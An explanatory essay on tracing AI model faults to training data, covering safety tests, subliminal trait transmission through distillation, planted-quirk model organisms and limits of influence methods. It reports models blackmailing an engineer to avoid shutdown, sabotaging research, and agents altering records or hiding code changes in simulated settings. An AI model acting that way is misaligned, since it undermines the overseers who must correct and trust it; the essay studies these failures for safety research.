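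Some of the faults had nothing to do with the content of the data. The model was a mixture of experts, and in the second pilot two of its layers sent far too many tokens to a few of their subnetworks. The average across all the layers looked normal, so the agents found the problem only by examining each layer separately. They traced it to an interaction between a change in the training code and the optimiser's settings. In another case, restarting a run on a different number of processors changed the order in which the model received its data.

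*No Second Run* reports that the agents helped resolve five such problems, each spanning several parts of the training system, in about a month. The team estimates that similar investigations can take months without the agents. It attributes much of the time saved to a shared record of code changes, data changes, test results and explanations the agents had already ruled out. The agents also used this record to connect an odd output to a data-processing decision made weeks earlier.

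## Which errors resist being traced to a cause?

The developers in *No Second Run* could trace their model's odd outputs because the training data contained text that closely resembled them. Many errors don't closely resemble any training text, and some are caused by something missing from the data.

### Missing data

In safety tests in 2025, AI models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. In the fictional scenario, the model worked as an agent, reading and sending emails on its own. It learned from the emails that it was going to be shut down and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude 4 models were among those that threatened to expose the affair.

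Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for the model's blackmail. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally encouraged it, or it might have been a side effect of training in other skills. The third explanation was that safety training had left a gap. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats without tools, so in an unfamiliar setting the model might have fallen back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave in stories. They concluded that this gap was largely responsible.

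In a test where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had improved the Claude character but left the model's expectations about other AIs largely unchanged. Researchers then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, none written specifically about blackmail, before the usual fine-tuning on chats, and misbehaviour fell significantly. Training on a larger set, which combined such stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

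The most direct test of the gap added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the chats used in safety training. The users' requests stayed the same and the tools were never useful, but the model improved somewhat faster on the blackmail test and similar tests.

None of this fully proves that the gap was the cause, because new training data can suppress a habit whatever its origin. Kutasov and colleagues argue against the first two explanations because behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning, even in a model without the extra documents. But that experiment used only tasks designed to teach harmlessness, so it is weak evidence about whether training in other skills encouraged blackmail. Nor did anyone retrain a model after removing the stories about badly behaved AIs from its pretraining data.

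Even when engineers know which test a model fails, they may not know what training data is missing. Anthropic first tried training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resists a temptation like the one in the test. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the replies also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens brought it to about 1%. A set of only 3 million tokens, made up of chats in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, did equally well although it looked nothing like the tests.

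Training data attribution could not have pointed to those chats. If $I(z_i)$ is the influence score of example $i$ and $\Delta w_i$ is a small change in its weight, the predicted change in the behaviour is

$$\Delta f \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} I(z_i)\, \Delta w_i$$

The sum covers only the $N$ examples in the training data, so an absent example can't appear in the ranking. Some other example will still rank first. For blackmail, it might be a science fiction story like the one Grosse and colleagues found behind a model's expressed wish to continue existing. The story may have contributed, but deleting it wouldn't teach the model how to behave as an agent. A person has to notice what the training data lacks, as with the missing children in Koh and Liang's hospital data.

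An engineer can also apply the influence formula to an invented example by treating its weight as rising from zero. The engineer can then compare candidate examples before training on any of them, but someone has to think of them first. Anthropic compared what its safety training covered with how people now used the model, added varied data, and checked the result on tests unlike that data. This is sensible, but there will always be more situations to cover. A later post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript in other simulated settings.

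### Causes that don't show in the text

Sometimes the responsible data is present but looks harmless. In **subliminal learning**, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) describes the usual experiment. A "teacher" model is instructed to love owls, then continues lists of random numbers. A filter discards replies that contain anything but numbers. A "student" model that starts from the same weights is trained on the lists, and afterwards it names the owl as its favourite animal much more often.

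Reading the lists doesn't reveal the trait. Cloud and colleagues had other language models judge the lists, and put hundreds or thousands of examples into a model's prompt, but neither method identified the animal.

A small signal in each list can add up across a dataset. If each list pushes the student 0.05 units towards owls and about 1 unit in a random direction, the signal in a single list is a twentieth of the noise, and a ranking of individual lists would be close to arbitrary. Averaged over 10,000 lists, the noise shrinks to 0.01 and the signal is five times as large, so the dataset as a whole clearly causes the trait. In practice the signal is less evenly spread, since earlier work found that a small fraction of the tokens carries most of it. But the methods that use those tokens to block the trait require knowing what the trait is.

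Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the trait can be detected in the original model's internals before any student trains on the data. They compared the model's average activations on 512 lists from a biased teacher with those on 512 ordinary lists, and found no trace of the animal. When the teacher's bias came from steering, the average gradient pointed partly towards the right animal, clearly in Gemma 2B and more weakly in Llama 3.1 8B. They found no trace of the animal in the gradients when the bias came from a written instruction. The successes depended on having a direction for each candidate animal, and Hadley and Gultepe say they would otherwise have been unlikely to identify the trait.

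The trait is easier to find once a student has trained. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that training shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction as the instruction shifts the teacher's. Resetting the student's activations along this direction to the original model's values removed more than half of the trait behaviour. When they removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the trait.

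The two studies disagree about teachers that receive a written instruction. Hadley and Gultepe found no comparable shift in their students, and a single steering vector trained on the lists didn't pass on the trait. They used different models, and they derived their animal directions from requests such as "Tell me about cats" instead of from the instruction. These differences could explain why they didn't see the shift, but not why the trained vector failed.

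All of these tests start from a known trait. A company that suspects a teacher model usually doesn't know what to look for, and the best reply so far to this problem comes from Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. Their method needs several datasets on different tasks, all written by the same teacher. It fine-tunes a separate copy of the original model on each dataset and records how the weights change. The skills that the copies learn vary from task to task, but the teacher's trait should affect every copy in much the same way. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change in the weights and the table $S$ records how the changes vary between datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

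$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1} \bar\Delta$$

When the directions vary independently, this divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose the average change is 5 along a direction for a skill, with a variance of 4, and 1 along the direction for the trait, with a variance of 0.01. The plain average points mostly towards the skill. After the division, the value is 1.25 for the skill and 100 for the trait.

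Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen 2.5 7B with ten tasks, including number lists, code and news summaries. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine. Subtracting the right amount of it removed the animal preference while preserving performance on the task. Moving the weights much further along the same direction made the model mention the animal in reply to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. An investigator could therefore discover the trait without guessing it first.

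The method returns a direction even when the teacher has no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It also relies on the trait appearing in all the datasets and not being needed for the tasks. Egan and colleagues haven't tested it on traits that appear only under certain conditions, or on anything more serious than animal preferences. It identifies the trait but not which examples passed it on.

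Subliminal learning may also be less common in practice than these experiments suggest. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that in open-weight models the effect disappears when developers fine-tune all the weights instead of a small LoRA adapter. It also depends heavily on context. One student named the wolf 50.4% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in training, but 12.9% with no system prompt. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the effect would also disappear in those models if all the weights were fine-tuned.

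No single audit is likely to catch every hidden trait. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) found that the right check depends on which part of the network carries the trait. A check before training worked well in a small artificial setting, but Madl found no such check that was reliable for the more natural traits in the study.

### Effects of combined data

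Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that training data with little effect on its own can matter once other data joins it.

Combined effects make it hard to assign responsibility. Suppose a fault appears in 1% of replies when a model trains without datasets A and B, in 1% when it trains with either one, and in 21% when it trains with both. An engineer who tested each dataset separately would clear both. An engineer who removed one at a time from the full mixture would find that either removal eliminates the whole 20-point rise, so the two effects would add up to 40 points. To see what happened, the engineer needs all four training runs:

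$$\text{interaction} = f(A \text{ and } B) - f(A) - f(B) + f(\text{neither})$$

Here the interaction is 21 - 1 - 1 + 1 = 20 points, so the entire rise comes from the combination. This test is practical for one suspected pair, but a training mixture with 1,000 datasets has 499,500 pairs. A record of what changed between a good model and a faulty one can narrow the search.

### When removing the data doesn't help

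Even when attribution finds relevant examples, deleting them may change very little. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the problem lies in the choice of examples or in what researchers do with them. They mainly tested abstention, a model's willingness to say that a question has no reliable answer. For four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by influence on this behaviour. They took 2.5% of the data from either end of the ranking and deleted the examples, doubled their weight or rewrote the replies. They then retrained each model with the data in the same order.

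Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had small, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the replies moved abstention in the intended direction in all four models, and by more than rewriting random examples did.

The researchers repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. The table shows scores on one test, where a higher score is safer and the unmodified training data gave 0.792:

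| Change to the selected examples | Predicted to strengthen refusal | Predicted to weaken refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Weight doubled | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

Deleting the examples in the first column and deleting those in the second gave the same result, close to the original score. If the influence scores were accurate for changes of this size, the first deletion would have made the model less safe and the second would have made it safer.

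Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores can identify good places to intervene even when deletion fails. The results for rewriting examples to refuse support this, because rewriting random examples barely changed the score. The results for rewriting examples to comply are less convincing. Rewriting random examples did almost as much damage as rewriting those with the highest influence, although the selected examples did more damage on several other tests.

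Rewriting the replies, like swapping the preference labels in Goodfire's experiment, is better evidence that a repair works than that the replies caused the error. Only deleting examples tests what the original replies contributed, and the deletions here suggest that no small group of examples was responsible. The model whose safety improved most after the rewriting also refused more harmless requests.

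Deleting training data can also fail to remove a habit because the model acquired it before fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee explain most of their failed attempts at filtering this way. To check this, they cut off the fine-tuned model's replies just before a habit appeared and had the model from before fine-tuning continue them. For most of the habits, the earlier model behaved similarly.

The exceptions were refusal and telling users that their feelings are valid, which the model did seem to learn in fine-tuning. When Rosser and Lee added the examples most associated with refusal to a training set of coding problems, the model refused more often. But filtering out the top 10% of the data, or even the top 25%, didn't clearly reduce the habit of validating feelings. Another reason for failure may be that very many examples each teach a little of the habit. The methods may also have picked the wrong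 examples.

The most surprising test concerned bold text, which is easy to find. Removing the bold markers from training examples didn't make the model use bold less often. But a reader who quickly repeated the test reported that removing them from a different part of the data did reduce the model's use of bold, so this result needs a more careful replication.

Filtering can work when the target is specific and the developer removes it early enough. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes models pretrained on data filtered to remove hazardous biological knowledge. Even after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of papers on the subject, these models did noticeably worse on a test of that knowledge than models pretrained on unfiltered data. A body of specialist knowledge has far fewer sources than a habit such as using bold text. Filtering only one stage of training is less reliable. The odd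 fan fiction in Dolci, for example, survived in the fine-tuning data.

### Test cases that may mislead

Researchers usually can't check an explanation of a natural error against a known answer, so they often plant a fault in a model and test whether a tool can find it. Such a model is called a **model organism**. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the way researchers plant a fault affects how easily a tool can find it.

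Researchers trained 61 models with about a billion parameters each to show one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods. In some, they trained a finished model on example conversations, documents describing the quirk, or preference pairs, with or without unrelated data. In the most realistic method, they added the quirk to the preference data that the model's developers had originally used. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, since a more frequent quirk could be easier to find.

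They also made 96 "students" by training clean models on replies from models that had the quirks. Each student's base model was different from its teacher's, to avoid subliminal learning.

One of the tools was an **activation oracle**, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its average accuracy in identifying the quirk was 41.1% for the directly trained models but only 16.3% for the students. For the models with the most realistic training, it was 10.8%. The tool's accuracy therefore depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models, even though the models behaved similarly.

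No simple rule predicts which models will be hard to read. Adding unrelated training data lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The ranking of training methods also depended on the quirk, the tool and the base model. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, so chance differences between runs probably don't explain the large gaps.

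A tool's success rate on planted faults measures how well it explains faults planted in a particular way, not how often it will explain a natural error. For example, the 12–15% success rate of natural language autoencoders on a modified Claude Haiku 3.5 comes from one model with one planted fault. Planting the same fault another way could produce a much higher or lower rate. Comparisons between tools are also uncertain, because a different training method can change which tool does best.

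Szablewski and colleagues didn't test training data attribution, but planted examples can be unrealistically easy to find with that method too, as the backdoor triggers were in Li and colleagues' tests.

Planted faults are still useful, since a tool that can't find them is unlikely to do better on subtler ones. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in many ways, including student models, and reporting how often each model shows the fault. Their study is limited to small models with harmless quirks. Natural faults in larger models could be harder to find, or easier if the model represents them more clearly.

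### Limits of principle and limits of present tools

Some of these obstacles would remain even with perfect tools. If a model makes an error because its training data lacked a useful example, a complete ranking of that data cannot include the missing example, and nobody can list every example that might have helped. If 100,000 examples each contributed slightly to a habit, a perfect attribution method would return 100,000 tiny scores rather than a single cause. When two datasets cause a fault only together, an experiment can show that both were necessary, but any division of responsibility between them is a convention.

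Tracing an error to its training data can also depend on what the developer has recorded. Two different training histories could in principle produce exactly the same weights, just as Kalman's gauge can give the same readings for different levels in two tanks. Examining the finished model could not then show which history produced it. The developer can avoid this problem by keeping the data and a log of the run, but an outsider with only the model cannot.

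A subliminal trait can go undetected before training because present tools are limited. The information must be in the data and the starting weights, since the student acquires the trait from them, but average activations and gradients don't always reveal it. Better tools might also recover the parts of activations that today's dictionaries miss, and more training runs would reduce the noise that hides small effects. Before using a suspicious dataset, a developer can already train a full copy of the intended model on it and examine what it learned. A smaller stand-in could miss the trait, which usually passes only between models that start from the same weights. Training a copy takes more computing power than inspecting the data, and the developer still has to guess which behaviour to test unless a method like Egan and colleagues' reveals the trait.
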